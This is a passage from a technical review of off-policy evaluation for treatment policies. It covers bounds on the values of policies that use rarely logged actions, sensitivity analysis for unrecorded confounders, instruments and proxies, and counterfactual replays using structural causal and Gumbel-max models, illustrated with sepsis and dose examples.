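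The death rule gives a lower bound whatever the rare treatments do. The averaging rule gives an upper bound if those treatments have "no hidden benefit", meaning that using one once and then following the policy is no better on average than using the well-logged ones. This would be true if rare treatments worked like the usual ones but carried some extra risk of death, but not if clinicians seldom used a treatment that helps. Which is the case cannot be determined from the records.

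| Policy | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption | Episodes with a rare treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using only well-logged treatments | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0% |
| BCQ, well-logged treatments only | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0% |
| BCQ, unrestricted | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 | 13% |
| Clinicians | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 | 48% |
| Random | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 | 99% |

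Alif and colleagues certify that one policy beats another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. They compared 50 policies from 20 learning methods on each of 50 simulated logs. When at least one policy in a pair could choose a rare treatment, they could certify only 6.6% of comparisons without the assumption and 46.3% with it. Many of the extra certifications are lost if rare treatments have even a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit, which lowers the share to 24.9%.

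Without the assumption, no policy in a separate set of 19 is certain to beat the clinicians or even the random policy. The averaging rule ranks unrestricted BCQ third in that set, but BCQ's range does not place it above any of the others. A ranking based only on the default rule would not show this uncertainty.

### Errors that the range does not cover

The team tested the method in a sepsis simulator whose transition probabilities are known. When they used the true probabilities for well-logged actions, none of the 152,237 certified comparisons was wrong. The proof guarantees 110,330 of these. The other 41,907 depended on the assumption of no hidden benefit, so they are better evidence that the method works in a plausible medical setting. In randomly generated environments where rare actions were made beneficial, 2,342 of the 3,459 claims that depended on the assumption were wrong. Among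 claims that could tolerate more than half of the largest possible hidden benefit, only 3% were wrong.

A real benchmark has to estimate its transition probabilities from records. When Alif and colleagues also estimated them this way, 10.6% of certified comparisons in the sepsis simulator were wrong. Most of the errors were in comparisons between two policies that never take rare actions and whose ranges have zero width. In one setting with 2,000 hospital episodes, five cautious learning methods beat a simpler one in the benchmark but lost to it under the simulator's true dynamics, so all 89 of their certified wins were wrong.

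Widening the ranges by resampling the hospital episodes cut the error rate from 11.0% to 2.4% across seven test settings, but it also cut the share of certified comparisons from 80% to 50%. Confidence sets with a proven 95% guarantee contained the true value every time, but they covered at least 94% of all possible values and certified no comparisons.

Bounds on unsupported actions do not allow for unrecorded confounders, so they can also be wrong when the recorded state is incomplete. When the benchmark left out whether patients had diabetes, which the simulated physician could see, 43.7% of certified comparisons were wrong, compared with 7.5% when it was included. These bounds also usually assume that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment. *Partial Identification of Policy Values under Network Interference* (2026) drops this assumption for settings such as social networks,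 where neighbours' treatments also affect a person's outcome.

### When the difference is known but the values are not

Suppose two policies both give half the patients the high dose. The first gives the other half the low dose, and the second gives them no drug. The first policy's value lies between 0.40 and 0.90, and the second's between 0.35 and 0.85. These ranges overlap almost completely, yet the first policy is better by 0.5 × (0.80 − 0.70) = 0.05 whatever the high dose does. The high dose contributes the same unknown amount to both values, so it cancels in the difference.

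Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, works out the general rule for one-step problems. For policies π₁ and π₂, the range for the difference in value has width

(u − l) × E[ Σ |π₁(a|s) − π₂(a|s)| ], summing over the unsupported actions in each state.

The width is zero if both policies give every unsupported action the same probability in each state. Subtracting the two separate ranges in the example would instead give a range from −0.45 to 0.55. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) reports the same pattern when a data release merges patients with different histories into one category. Two policies' values can both be ambiguous even when the difference between them is known exactly, and a range computed directly for the difference is never wider than one built from separate ranges.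 The 6.6% from ICU-Sepsis comes from comparing separate ranges, so it may be a little too low for pairs of policies that share rare treatments.

Li used the rule to evaluate selectors, which are programs that choose which software tool an AI agent should call. The tasks came from a public collection of 1,930 requests, and the logs left out a random quarter of the tools. The baseline selector matched words in the request to words in the tool's description. In all five runs, neither its value nor that of a newly trained selector could be determined. The range for the difference between the two values had an average width of 0.13, on a scale where a correct call earns 1 and a wrong call earns −1.

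Li then changed the new selector so that it kept the baseline's choice whenever the two disagreed and at least one of their choices was missing from the log. This made the difference identifiable in all five runs. When the selector instead abstained whenever its own choice was missing, the average width of the range increased to 0.21. The baseline still called some of the missing tools, and their unknown values no longer cancelled where both selectors had made the same choice.

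An identifiable difference can still be too small to detect. Each run had only 57 to 132 test tasks, and after allowing for sampling error, Li could not certify an improvement in any run. A policy that keeps the baseline's choice also keeps its risks, so if the baseline gives half its patients a lethal dose, a policy can be certain to improve on it and still give half its patients a lethal dose.

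The cancellation is exact only for single decisions. In longer episodes, two policies may both give the high dose in some state but reach that state with different frequencies. If the first reaches it in 50% of episodes and the second in 30%, the unknown effect of the high dose does not cancel for the extra 20% of episodes in which the first policy reaches the state.

### The objection that ranges are too wide

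A doctor who asks whether a policy is safe and hears "between 40% and 90% survival" may reasonably feel that the evaluator has avoided the question. Manski reports that social scientists had long dismissed bounds as hard to estimate and uninformative. He replies that when outcomes have a limited range, bounds are easy to estimate and always rule out some values, unless all the relevant data are missing. But bounds that rule out some values can still be too wide to guide a choice, as on ICU-Sepsis, where they couldn't show that random treatment was worse than the best known policy.

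Still, a single number from the same records would contain no more information, and the width of the range shows how much of that number would come from an assumption. Manski (1995) argues in *Learning about Social Programs from Experiments with Random Assignment of Treatments* that findings are more widely credible when they rest on weaker assumptions. This matters when the people who have to accept a decision disagree about how the drug works. If one expects survival to keep rising with dose and another expects toxicity, both can accept the range of 0.40 to 0.90 and see that they disagree about L.

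Ranges are also much narrower for policies that stay close to the log. A policy that gives 5% of patients the high dose and the rest the low dose would save between 76% and 81% of patients. The low end assumes the high dose kills everyone who gets it, and it is still above the existing 74%. This does not make the policy a good idea, because in the worst case, out of every 1,000 patients, it would kill 40 who would have lived on the low dose.

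If the range doesn't show which policy is better, the evaluator needs a rule for choosing between them. *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems* (Manski, 1999) treats this choice as a problem in its own right. A pessimistic rule picks the policy with the highest lower bound, which here gives everyone the low dose. Another common rule minimises the largest possible regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy in hindsight. If a share x of patients gets the high dose and the rest get the low dose, the shortfall is 0.8x if the high dose kills everyone and 0.2(1 − x) if it saves everyone. The larger of the two is smallest at x = 0.2, so this rule gives the high dose to a fifth of the patients. Such hedging is hard to defend when the untried option may be lethal, though it may be sensible for choosing advertisements.

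Manski sees only two ways to judge between models that fit the same data but disagree elsewhere, which are to assess how plausible they are or to collect data where their predictions differ. In the dose example, data collection could start with a trial of a slightly higher dose. If survival changes by at most 0.2 per dose step, raising the low dose by a quarter of a step would lower survival by at most five percentage points. If 80% of the patients in the trial survived, the lower bound for the proposed policy would rise from 0.70 to 0.725. But the five-point cap on the risk to those patients assumes the same limit of 0.2, which nobody has confirmed beyond the low dose.

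## Allowing for unrecorded reasons behind logged choices

The ranges for unsupported actions rely on the assumption that the logged outcomes of supported actions show those actions' effects. That assumption is safe in the dose example, where each patient's dose was chosen at random. But doctors usually have reasons for choosing a treatment, and the records may leave some of them out. If an unrecorded factor influenced both the action and its outcome, statisticians call it a confounder.

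### How a well-covered action can look harmful

Suppose 1,000 patients include 500 severe cases and 500 mild ones, and a drug helps both groups.

| Patients | Survival without the drug | Survival with the drug | Share that doctors treat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Mild | 90% | 95% | 20% |

Doctors give a drug to 400 severe and 100 mild patients, of whom 200 and 95 survive, or 59% overall. The 500 untreated patients are mostly mild cases, and 80% of them survive. Treating everyone rather than no one would raise survival from 65% to 72.5%, but if nobody recorded severity, the drug appears to lower survival by 21 percentage points.

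The log passes the coverage checks. For a policy that treats everyone, the average importance weight is 1 and the effective sample size is 500. Importance weighting and a model fitted to the treated patients both estimate the policy's value at 59%, which is wrong. A larger log would make the estimate more precise but would not correct the error. If the log recorded severity, the evaluator could average the two groups' survival rates and get the correct value, 72.5%.

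The size of the error is the share of patients who did not get the action, multiplied by how much better or worse they would have done with it than the patients who got it. Here it is 0.5 × (86% − 59%), or 13.5 percentage points.

Rare actions are especially prone to this bias because the people who receive them can be very unusual, while those who receive a common action resemble the whole population. Suppose doctors treat only 8% of severe and 2% of mild patients. Four in five treated patients are still severe, so the estimate for the drug is still 59%, which is 13.5 points too low. The untreated patients now make up 95% of the total, and their survival rate of 65.8% is close to the true 65%.

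Unrecorded reasons can make an action look more dangerous or safer than it is. Hard braking looks dangerous in a driving log that omits obstacles, because drivers brake hard when a crash is near. Overtaking on a narrow road may look safe because drivers do it only when they can see that the road is clear. The second error is worse for safety, since a policy that lacks this information would also overtake when the road is not clear.

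### Sequential ignorability

Most off-policy evaluation assumes sequential ignorability, which means that at every step, given the recorded history, the logged action is independent of the rewards and states that would follow under any series of actions. In the drug example, this assumption fails because treatment is a sign of severity, which affects survival.

The assumption is true by design if the actions were chosen at random or by a program using only recorded information. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) consider it almost always false when the behaviour policy is unknown. Clinicians use what they see and hear at the bedside, and even automated systems in technology firms depend on features that nobody logs. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*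 (2026) addresses a harder version of the problem, in which the new policy will also serve a population different from the one in the log.

### Limiting the hidden influence

Sensitivity analysis replaces sequential ignorability with a limit on how strongly hidden factors influenced the logged choices. A common version, the marginal sensitivity model, works with odds, meaning the probability of an action divided by the probability of not taking it. It assumes that

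1/Γ ≤ (odds of the action given the state and the hidden factor) / (odds given the state alone) ≤ Γ.

Γ = 1 means no confounding. In the drug example, doctors treat half the patients overall, so the odds of treatment are 1. The odds are 4 for severe patients and 1/4 for mild ones, so the true Γ is 4.

The correct importance weight would use the probability of the action given the hidden factor, which nobody knows. But if p is the probability given the recorded state alone, the limit implies that one divided by the unknown probability lies between

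1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/p − 1).

With Γ = 4, this range is 1.25 to 5 for an action taken half the time, and 5.75 to 77 for one taken 5% of the time. To find the lowest value consistent with the log, the evaluator gives survivors the smallest weights and those who died the largest, while keeping the average weight at 1/p. Reversing the weights gives the highest value.

| Limit Γ | Survival if everyone gets the drug | Survival if nobody does |
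|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 80% |
| 2 | 44% to 69% | 70% to 85% |
| 4 | 37% to 74% | 50% to 88% |
| no limit | 30% to 80% | 40% to 90% |
| truth | 72.5% | 65% |

At Γ = 2, neither range contains the true value, and the drug still looks harmful. The two ranges first touch at Γ = 2.05. Namkoong and colleagues call such a threshold the design sensitivity. The evaluator can report it without choosing Γ, and doctors can then judge whether an unrecorded factor could plausibly double the odds of treatment.

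### One confounded decision or many

Namkoong and colleagues use a slightly different Γ, which compares the odds for two patients with the same records but different hidden factors. On their scale, the drug example has Γ = 16, since severe patients' odds of 4 are 16 times mild patients' odds of 1/4.

They show with a simple case why confounding at every step is so damaging. An episode succeeds if a hidden coin toss comes up heads, and the actions have no effect. With Γ = 2, the behaviour policy takes action 1 at each step with probability 59% after heads and 41% after tails. After ten steps, an episode consisting entirely of action 1 is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely after heads as after tails. Off-policy evaluation therefore estimates that always taking action 1 succeeds 97% of the time, when the truth is 50%. If the coin influenced only one of the ten decisions, the estimate would be 59%. Worst-case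 bounds that allow for hidden influence at every step have to cover errors as large as the one in the 97% estimate, so they soon become too wide to use.

Sometimes only one decision is plausibly confounded. For example, an undiagnosed heart condition may partly influence an emergency doctor's decision whether to give antibiotics, after which a trained team follows protocols based on recorded measurements. For these cases, Namkoong and colleagues first derive a simple lower bound that divides every positive weighted return by Γ and multiplies every negative one by Γ. This bound is too pessimistic because it treats good outcomes as over-represented and bad ones as under-represented by the full factor at once. Their better bound also requires the correction factors to average 1. The evaluator can compute it by fitting a regression that penalises predictions above the observed outcome Γ times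 as heavily as predictions below it.

They tested both bounds in simulators where the true values were known. One test compared giving antibiotics at the start of sepsis treatment with withholding them, in episodes of up to five steps. The true Γ was 5. The better bound showed that antibiotics were superior for any assumed Γ up to 5.6, while the simple one did so only up to 1.75.

The other simulator modelled two ways of helping minimally verbal children with autism to communicate. The adaptive policy began with language therapy and added a speech device after 12 weeks for children who responded slowly, and the other policy used the device throughout. The hidden factor influenced which children the clinicians switched to the device. When the adaptive policy was actually worse and the true Γ was 2, standard evaluation ranked it first, but the new bound showed that confounding could explain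 its apparent advantage. When the adaptive policy was actually better, the bound confirmed this up to Γ = 4.2.

Estimates were unreliable beyond about ten steps because too few logged episodes resembled the target policy. The method is also hard to extend to between two and five confounded decisions, because the optimisation problem is no longer convex and a search may stop at a bound that is not the true worst case.

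### Long horizons

*Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) handles processes that run indefinitely by replacing the product of weights with a ratio of visit frequencies. Kallus and Zhou assume that this ratio depends only on the recorded state, which broadly rules out hidden factors that past actions can change. They warn that bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative" without such a restriction.

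Under the marginal sensitivity model, each possible set of true action probabilities implies a set of visit ratios, which determines a policy value. The bounds are the lowest and highest of these values. They are sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with the data and the assumptions. A linear program can check one candidate set of ratios, but finding the extremes is a hard non-convex problem, so Kallus and Zhou use an approximate search.

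Kallus and Zhou first tested their bounds on a random walk between two states. The logged policy seemed to choose its two actions equally often, but a hidden factor shifted the probability to 25% or 75%, which corresponds to Γ = 3. The bounds at Γ = 3 contained the true value of 1.5 for every version of the walk they tried. The second test used a 3×3 grid with hazards and a wind that the logged policy could observe but the evaluator could not. The bounds settled as the log grew from 250 to 10,000 steps, though larger values of Γ tended to give more error in short logs. Both problems are tiny. Kallus and Zhou recommend using the results to decide whether to collect more data or run a trial, not to replace a trial.

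*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) improves on these bounds. It gives sharp bounds for any number of actions, whereas an earlier method was sharp only for two. It assumes that hidden factors do not carry over from one step to the next.

Alvarez and Ferrando (2026), in *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, make a similar assumption about how long confounding lasts and need no Γ. For each action, the range for the probability of each next state is as wide as the share of cases that did not get that action, so it is 0.90 wide for an action that doctors choose 10% of the time. They apply this to an invented cohort of a million HIV patients with two treatment decisions, of which only the first is confounded. Treating at both visits gives an average count of CD4 immune cells between 140 and 156, while no other fixed plan can exceed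 135, so treating at both visits is the best fixed plan even in the worst case. The hidden factor can only change the viral load at the second visit, which shifts the final count by at most 33.

In the second example, doctors give 70% of moderately ill patients an intensive treatment. Standard treatment has a higher value on the recorded data (0.68, against 0.62 for intensive treatment) but a lower worst-case value (0.48 against 0.55), so a cautious rule would switch to the intensive treatment. The intensive treatment has the better worst case largely because doctors use it more often, which is not evidence that it works better.

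### Choosing the limit

*Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes the choice of sensitivity limit as unresolved. One approach is to set the limit by comparing hidden factors with recorded ones. Bruns-Smith and Zhou (2023), in *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals*, argue that in lung cancer prevention, an unrecorded factor is very unlikely to matter more than whether the patient smokes. The evaluator can measure how much smoking shifts the odds of treatment and use that as the limit. This works only if the records contain the most important factors.

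Researchers can also tighten the bounds by assuming a limit on the hidden factor's effect on outcomes, as *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) shows. For treatments that change over time, *Quantifying Robustness to Unmeasured Confounding in Time-Varying Treatment Confounder Settings* (2026) calculates how strong a confounder would have to be at each stage to erase the apparent effect. The results can show which period most needs better records.

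### Instruments and proxies

Extra data can sometimes identify the value itself instead of a range. An instrument is something that changes which action people take but affects the outcome only through that action. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the example of travel time to a specialist hospital, which affects whether a newborn gets intensive care. The simplest estimate is

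effect of the action = (difference in outcome) / (difference in how often people take the action),

where both differences compare people with different values of the instrument. Suppose living near a hospital raises the treatment rate by 20 points among both severe and mild patients in the drug example. Survival is then 1.5 points higher near the hospital, and 1.5/20 gives the correct benefit of 7.5 points. The estimate would be wrong if families near hospitals were also richer and healthier. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *An Instrumental Variable Approach to Confounded Off-Policy Evaluation*, extend instruments to processes without a fixed end and apply their method to data from a short-video platform.

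Proxies are noisy signs of the hidden factor. The usual method needs two, one related to the choice of action and one to the outcome, and the two must be independent once the hidden factor is known. The evaluator looks for a "bridge function" of the outcome proxy that has the same average as the outcome at every value of the action proxy. Averaging this function over everyone then gives the effect of the action. The method requires that such a function exists and, in many versions, that the proxies vary enough with the hidden factor to distinguish its values, a condition called completeness. *Cross-fitted Proximal Learning for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still assumes both conditions. Rawat reports that in a medical simulator where diabetes was partly recorded, a proxy method ranked policies correctly in 82% to 100% of cases where ordinary estimators failed.

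### Penalising confounding during learning

A learner can also avoid actions whose value depends heavily on what the hidden factors might be. Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, train several models, or "worlds", that each reproduce the log with a different hidden factor. They call the variance of an action's value across these worlds its delphic uncertainty, u, and subtract it during learning:

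adjusted target = usual target − λu(s,a)

In the drug example, the value of treating everyone is 59% in a world with no hidden factor and 72.5% in a world with hidden severity. Both worlds fit the log perfectly, so data from more patients would not reduce the disagreement. An ordinary ensemble would miss it, because every member would leave out the hidden factor and estimate 59%. However, the method trains only a few of the possible worlds, so the penalty is not a guaranteed bound.

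Pace and colleagues tested the method on records of more than 33,000 intensive-care stays. They hid some variables from the learner, then used those variables to evaluate the resulting policies. With 14 variables hidden, the method scored 62.2 and conservative Q-learning scored 59.3. With none hidden, the method scored 67.6 and conservative Q-learning scored 68.2, a difference within the margin of error. The evaluation could not correct for anything the hospital had never recorded.

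Their data also suggest that realistic values of Γ can be large. Hiding age alone made some treatment probabilities differ by a factor of 48 between patients who otherwise looked the same. The corresponding odds ratio is at least 48, far above the 5.6 that the better bound tolerated in the sepsis simulator. Errors in the fitted probabilities may partly explain such maximum ratios, but the ratios are still a reason to doubt that a Γ of 2 or 3 is cautious.

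### Which assumptions can be tested

| Assumption | Can data test it? |
|---|---|
| Sequential ignorability | Not with one ordinary log; logs from several places can sometimes refute it |
| Only one decision is confounded | No; it depends on knowing how people made the decisions |
| Hidden influence is at most Γ | No; the evaluator can only compare it with recorded factors |
| Hidden factors do not persist | Partly, through the Markov property |
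| The instrument changes the action | Yes |
| The instrument has no other effect on the outcome | Not in general |
| The proxies satisfy completeness | No |

Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under some technical conditions, if the recorded states have the Markov property, any hidden factor that affects actions does not directly depend on its own earlier values. The evaluator can therefore check whether earlier states help to predict the next state, given the current one. If they do, including them in the current state may help. A lasting trait, such as a patient's medical history or social circumstances, may still violate the assumption that hidden factors don't persist. In that case, Bruns-Smith and Zhou recommend recording more information instead of using their bounds. Passing the test does not rule out confounding, because a hidden factor that arises anew at each step can still bias every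 estimate.

*Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses data from several places. Suppose the hospitals in the drug example differ only in their share of severe patients. A hospital with 20% severe cases treats 32% of its patients, and 72.5% of those treated survive. A hospital with 80% severe cases treats 68%, and 53% of those treated survive. A link between treatment rates and survival among the treated suggests a confounder if the hospitals' treatment habits and quality of care vary independently. If hospitals that treat more patients also give worse care, the same pattern would appear without a confounder.

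## Asking what another action would have done in the same case

A hospital reviewing the death of a patient who got no drug wants to know whether she would have lived on the low dose. Her death is evidence about how ill or unlucky she was, so an 80% survival rate on that dose is not enough to answer the question. Counterfactual reasoning uses this evidence by inferring the chance factors in the recorded episode, changing the action, and replaying the episode with the same chance factors.

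### Infer, change, replay

A structural causal model makes these steps exact. It has a set of variables X, a set of independent noise variables U with a stated distribution, and a function for each variable:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

The functions are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from U. In reinforcement learning, the next state is a function of the current state, the action and U. Changing the action does not change U.

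For the dose example, let U be a single number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. Suppose a patient survives without the drug if U is at most 0.70, and survives on the low dose if U is at most 0.80. This model reproduces both survival rates in the trial.

1. Infer: the patient died without the drug, so her U was between 0.70 and 1.
2. Change: replace "no drug" with "low dose".
3. Replay: she now survives if U is between 0.70 and 0.80, which is a third of the possible range.

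The low dose would have saved her with probability 1/3. Suppose instead that the low dose saves everyone whose U is at least 0.20. Survival on the low dose is still 80%, so no trial can distinguish this model from the first. But under this model, the low dose would certainly have saved her, and it would have killed everyone with U below 0.20, all of whom survive without it.

Neither model has a function for the high dose, and any function we added would fit the log.

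### How many patients the low dose could kill

Each patient belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether they would live or die under each action. Let h be the share of patients who would die only under the low dose, and s the share who would live only under it.

| | Lives on low dose | Dies on low dose | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives without drug | 0.70 − h | h | 0.70 |
| Dies without drug | s | 0.20 − h | 0.30 |
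| Total | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |

No share can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 0.20. The first model above has h = 0 and the second has h = 0.20, so both ends are possible. The left column also gives s = h + 0.10, so the low dose saves between 10% and 30% of patients. For someone who died without the drug, the probability that the low dose would have saved them is s/0.30, or between 1/3 and 1. For someone who died on the low dose, the probability that they would have lived without it is h/0.20, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so a court could not settle that case from the trial alone.

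*What's the Harm?* (2022) derives sharp bounds on the share of people a treatment harms. Recorded differences between patients can narrow these bounds. Suppose a fifth of the patients had been very ill, with survival of 10% without the drug and 20% on the low dose, and the rates for the rest were 85% and 95%. Overall survival would still be 70% and 80%, but the low dose could kill at most 10% of the very ill patients and 5% of the others, or 6% of all patients.

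A common way to get a single answer is to assume monotonicity, which means that the action with the better average never makes anyone worse off. This sets h to zero. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, call such assumptions plausible but untestable. Monotonicity can't help determine whether a drug with the better average kills some patients who would otherwise have lived, because it assumes there are no such patients.

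### The Gumbel-max model

With more than two possible outcomes, monotonicity no longer determines the counterfactual. Oberst and Sontag propose a model for this case. Each possible outcome j gets a score, and the highest score decides what happens:

score of j = log pⱼ + gⱼ

Here pⱼ is the probability of outcome j under the action taken, and gⱼ is a random draw from the Gumbel distribution, so outcome j has the highest score with probability pⱼ. To replay an episode, the evaluator samples values of g that are consistent with the recorded outcome, replaces p with the probabilities p′ under the other action, and finds which outcome now has the highest score.

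This model satisfies a condition that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability. If outcome i occurred, the replay can end in a different outcome j only if

p′ⱼ / pⱼ > p′ᵢ / pᵢ.

In other words, the other action must have raised the probability of j relative to that of i. With two outcomes, this implies monotonicity, so in a Gumbel-max model of the dose trial, the low dose kills nobody who would otherwise live.

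Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, show that stability can also allow outcomes it seems designed to exclude. In their example, a patient's outcome is bad, better or best with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 without treatment, and 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 with it. Treatment makes "better" less likely and leaves the probability of "bad" unchanged, so stability allows that an untreated patient whose outcome was "better" would have had a bad outcome if treated. The probability of this is about 6% under the Gumbel-max model. It can be anywhere from 0 to 33% under other models that satisfy stability, and from 0 to 67% if stability is not required. The correct probability is 0 if doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse.

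### How replays exposed a bad policy

Oberst and Sontag tested their method on a simulator of sepsis treatment. The simulated patients have four vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose), and the treatments are antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation. A patient dies when at least three vital signs are out of range, and is discharged when all four are normal and all treatment has stopped. The reward is 1 for discharge, −1 for death, and 0 if the patient is still in hospital after 20 steps. A fifth of the patients have diabetes, which makes their glucose fluctuate more.

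The behaviour policy was close to optimal but took a random action 5% of the time. Oberst and Sontag fitted a dynamics model to 1,000 of its episodes, deliberately leaving out glucose and diabetes, then computed the best policy under that model. They repeated the whole process 100 times.

| Quantity | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Behaviour policy, observed | 0.31 |
| New policy, weighted importance sampling on the training episodes | 0.61 |
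| New policy, weighted importance sampling on new episodes | 0.32 |
| New policy, rollouts in the fitted model | 0.81 |
| New policy, true value | −0.27 |

The importance-sampling estimates varied widely between repetitions, but the rollout estimates were consistently too optimistic. In the main example, the average over replayed episodes was about as optimistic as the rollout estimates, because replays use the same fitted transition probabilities.

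However, each replay is of a particular patient, so a doctor can read that patient's chart. Oberst and Sontag replayed every episode five times and compared the most common result with what had happened. In about 10% of episodes, the patient had died but the replays mostly ended in discharge. In one such case, the chart showed dangerously low glucose at times when the new policy would have stopped all treatment. The model had no glucose data, and glucose was usually normal, so it had learned that stopping treatment tends to lead to discharge once the other three signs are normal.

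The reviewers used the replays to choose which charts to read, but the evidence of the mistake came from glucose readings that the model did not use. Without those readings, the same replays would have looked like evidence that the policy saves lives. Even when the model included glucose and diabetes, rollouts put the new policy's value at 0.58, while the true value was −0.19, so missing variables were not the only problem.

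### Learning from replayed episodes

In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) prove that replays and ordinary rollouts give the same value on average when the model is perfect. They expect replays to estimate that average better when the model is right about the effects of actions but wrong about the circumstances in which they are taken, because a replay infers those circumstances from a real episode instead of generating them from the model.

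They tested this on a version of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes three boxes onto three targets in a 10×10 grid. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Noise hides each square from the player 90% of the time. They gave the model the true rules for movement, observation and reward, so it had to learn only the starting layouts. Layouts generated by the model were often unsolvable, so rollouts from them gave poor estimates of a policy's value. Layouts inferred from complete 50-step episodes gave accurate estimates, even though the logged player had moved at random. Importance weighting had relative errors above 0.8 on this task.

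Their learning algorithm, counterfactually guided policy search, infers a layout from each logged episode, simulates ten alternative episodes in that layout, and shifts the policy towards the actions that earned high returns. It outperformed a version that used invented layouts and one that inferred the layout from the first observation alone.

The test conditions were favourable. The model had the true rules and access to the true layouts during training, and an expert policy helped to choose the simulated actions. For an untried drug, nobody knows the rule that links the action to its outcome. Buesing and colleagues also warn that poor inference can lead the model to attribute a bad result to the action when the circumstances caused it, which makes the alternatives look too good.

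### Bounding over all compatible models

The main objection to single-model replays is that other models fit the same data but give different answers. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021), Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues accept this and suggest choosing the model by a measurable criterion, such as low variance in the estimated effects. This makes the answers more stable, but it is not evidence that the chosen model is true.

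Haugh and Singal instead search over all compatible models for the lowest and highest answers. Their case concerns a woman who died of breast cancer after her insurer wrongly refused to pay for scans. A court wants to know the probability that she would have lived if she had been screened. Nobody recorded how the cancer progressed, so the method first samples possible histories that fit her records. In their model, an undiagnosed invasive cancer has about a 15% chance of killing the patient in each period, compared with about 1% for one under treatment. A patient who died soon after treatment began therefore probably had an unusually aggressive cancer, and earlier scans would have been less likely to save her. Haugh and Singal also show that Gumbel-max is not the only model that satisfies counterfactual stability, a question that Oberst and Sontag had left open.

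Searching over all models is slow for large problems. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2025), in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes*, derive formulas that avoid the search when all relevant states are recorded and there are no confounders. Let p be the probability of the recorded outcome under the recorded action, and p′ the probability of some outcome under a different action. Without further assumptions, the counterfactual probability of the second outcome lies between

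max(0, (p + p′ − 1)/p) and min(1, p′/p).

For the patient who died without the drug, p = 0.30 and p′ = 0.80, which gives the same range of 1/3 to 1 as before. Such ranges soon become too wide over many steps, so Lally and colleagues add counterfactual stability and a related assumption that observing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the replay, and that a possible outcome that did not occur cannot become more likely.

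They then look for the policy with the highest worst-case value across all remaining models. In the sepsis simulator, with rewards on a different scale, the worst-case value averaged 1,660 for their policy and −85 for the Gumbel-max policy. The comparison favours their method because it optimises this value. For a sepsis episode that had ended in catastrophe, the Gumbel-max policy did better on average.

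These formulas require exact transition probabilities. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends them to probabilities estimated from data. In a grid-navigation task where the target policy's true value was 333, the bounds averaged 183 to 398 with 10,000 episodes and 241 to 389 with a million. With exact probabilities, they were 249 to 387. This remaining width comes from not knowing the causal model, so more data cannot remove it.

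The newer method also finds the smallest number of action changes that would have guaranteed a given expected result under every compatible model. In one episode that ended in a fire, changing one action kept most replays out of the fire, but it took two changes for more than 60% of them to reach the goal. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed, so an investigator who relied on it might blame a single action even though changing that action would not reliably have prevented the accident.

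### Penalising harm to individuals

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, account for harm to individuals in the learner's objective. In their opening example, four patients each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the cases it leaves the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery at only the first point lowers the total to 29 and the share of cases with harm to a quarter.

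They define the harm rate of action a in state x, relative to a reference action a′, as

HR(x; a, a′) = the probability that Y(a) < Y(a′) in state x,

where Y is the immediate outcome. A second measure, the harm value, also takes into account how much worse the outcome is. The method has two stages. The first estimates the harm rate for every record and subtracts β times that rate from the recorded outcome, where β sets how much the learner should avoid harm. The second runs fitted Q-iteration, a relative of fitted Q evaluation that learns the best policy instead of evaluating a given one, on the adjusted outcomes.

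The harm rate depends on how a patient's outcomes under the two actions are related, which no data can show. Li and colleagues assume a known form for this relationship (a copula) with a chosen correlation ρ. With normally distributed outcomes,

HR = Φ( (mean under a′ − mean under a) / σ ), where σ² = σₐ² + σₐ′² − 2ρσₐσₐ′.

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σₐ and σₐ′ are the standard deviations of the outcomes under the two actions. If a is better than a′ by 1 on average and both standard deviations are 2, the harm rate is 36% when ρ = 0, 13% when ρ = 0.9 and zero when ρ = 1. Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ.

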